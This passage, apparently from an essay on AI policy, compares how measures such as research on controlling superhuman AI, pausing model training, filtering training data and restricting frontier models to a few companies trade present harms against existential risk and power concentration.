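| Studying how to control AI far more capable than people | Little for today's victims | Possibly large |
| Halting the training of more capable models | None for harms from models already in use | Possibly large |

Swoboda and colleagues give the similar example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may be a priority for people concerned with present harms but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to reduce that risk. In such cases the two camps have to compete for the same staff and money, and searching for common ground would only hide the need to choose between their priorities.

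Some measures reduce one danger but make another worse. If governments allowed only a few companies to hold the most capable models, terrorists might find it harder to get one, but those companies would gain power over everyone else. People who agree that both dangers are real could still reasonably disagree about the restriction, depending on whether they fear an engineered pandemic or concentrated power more.
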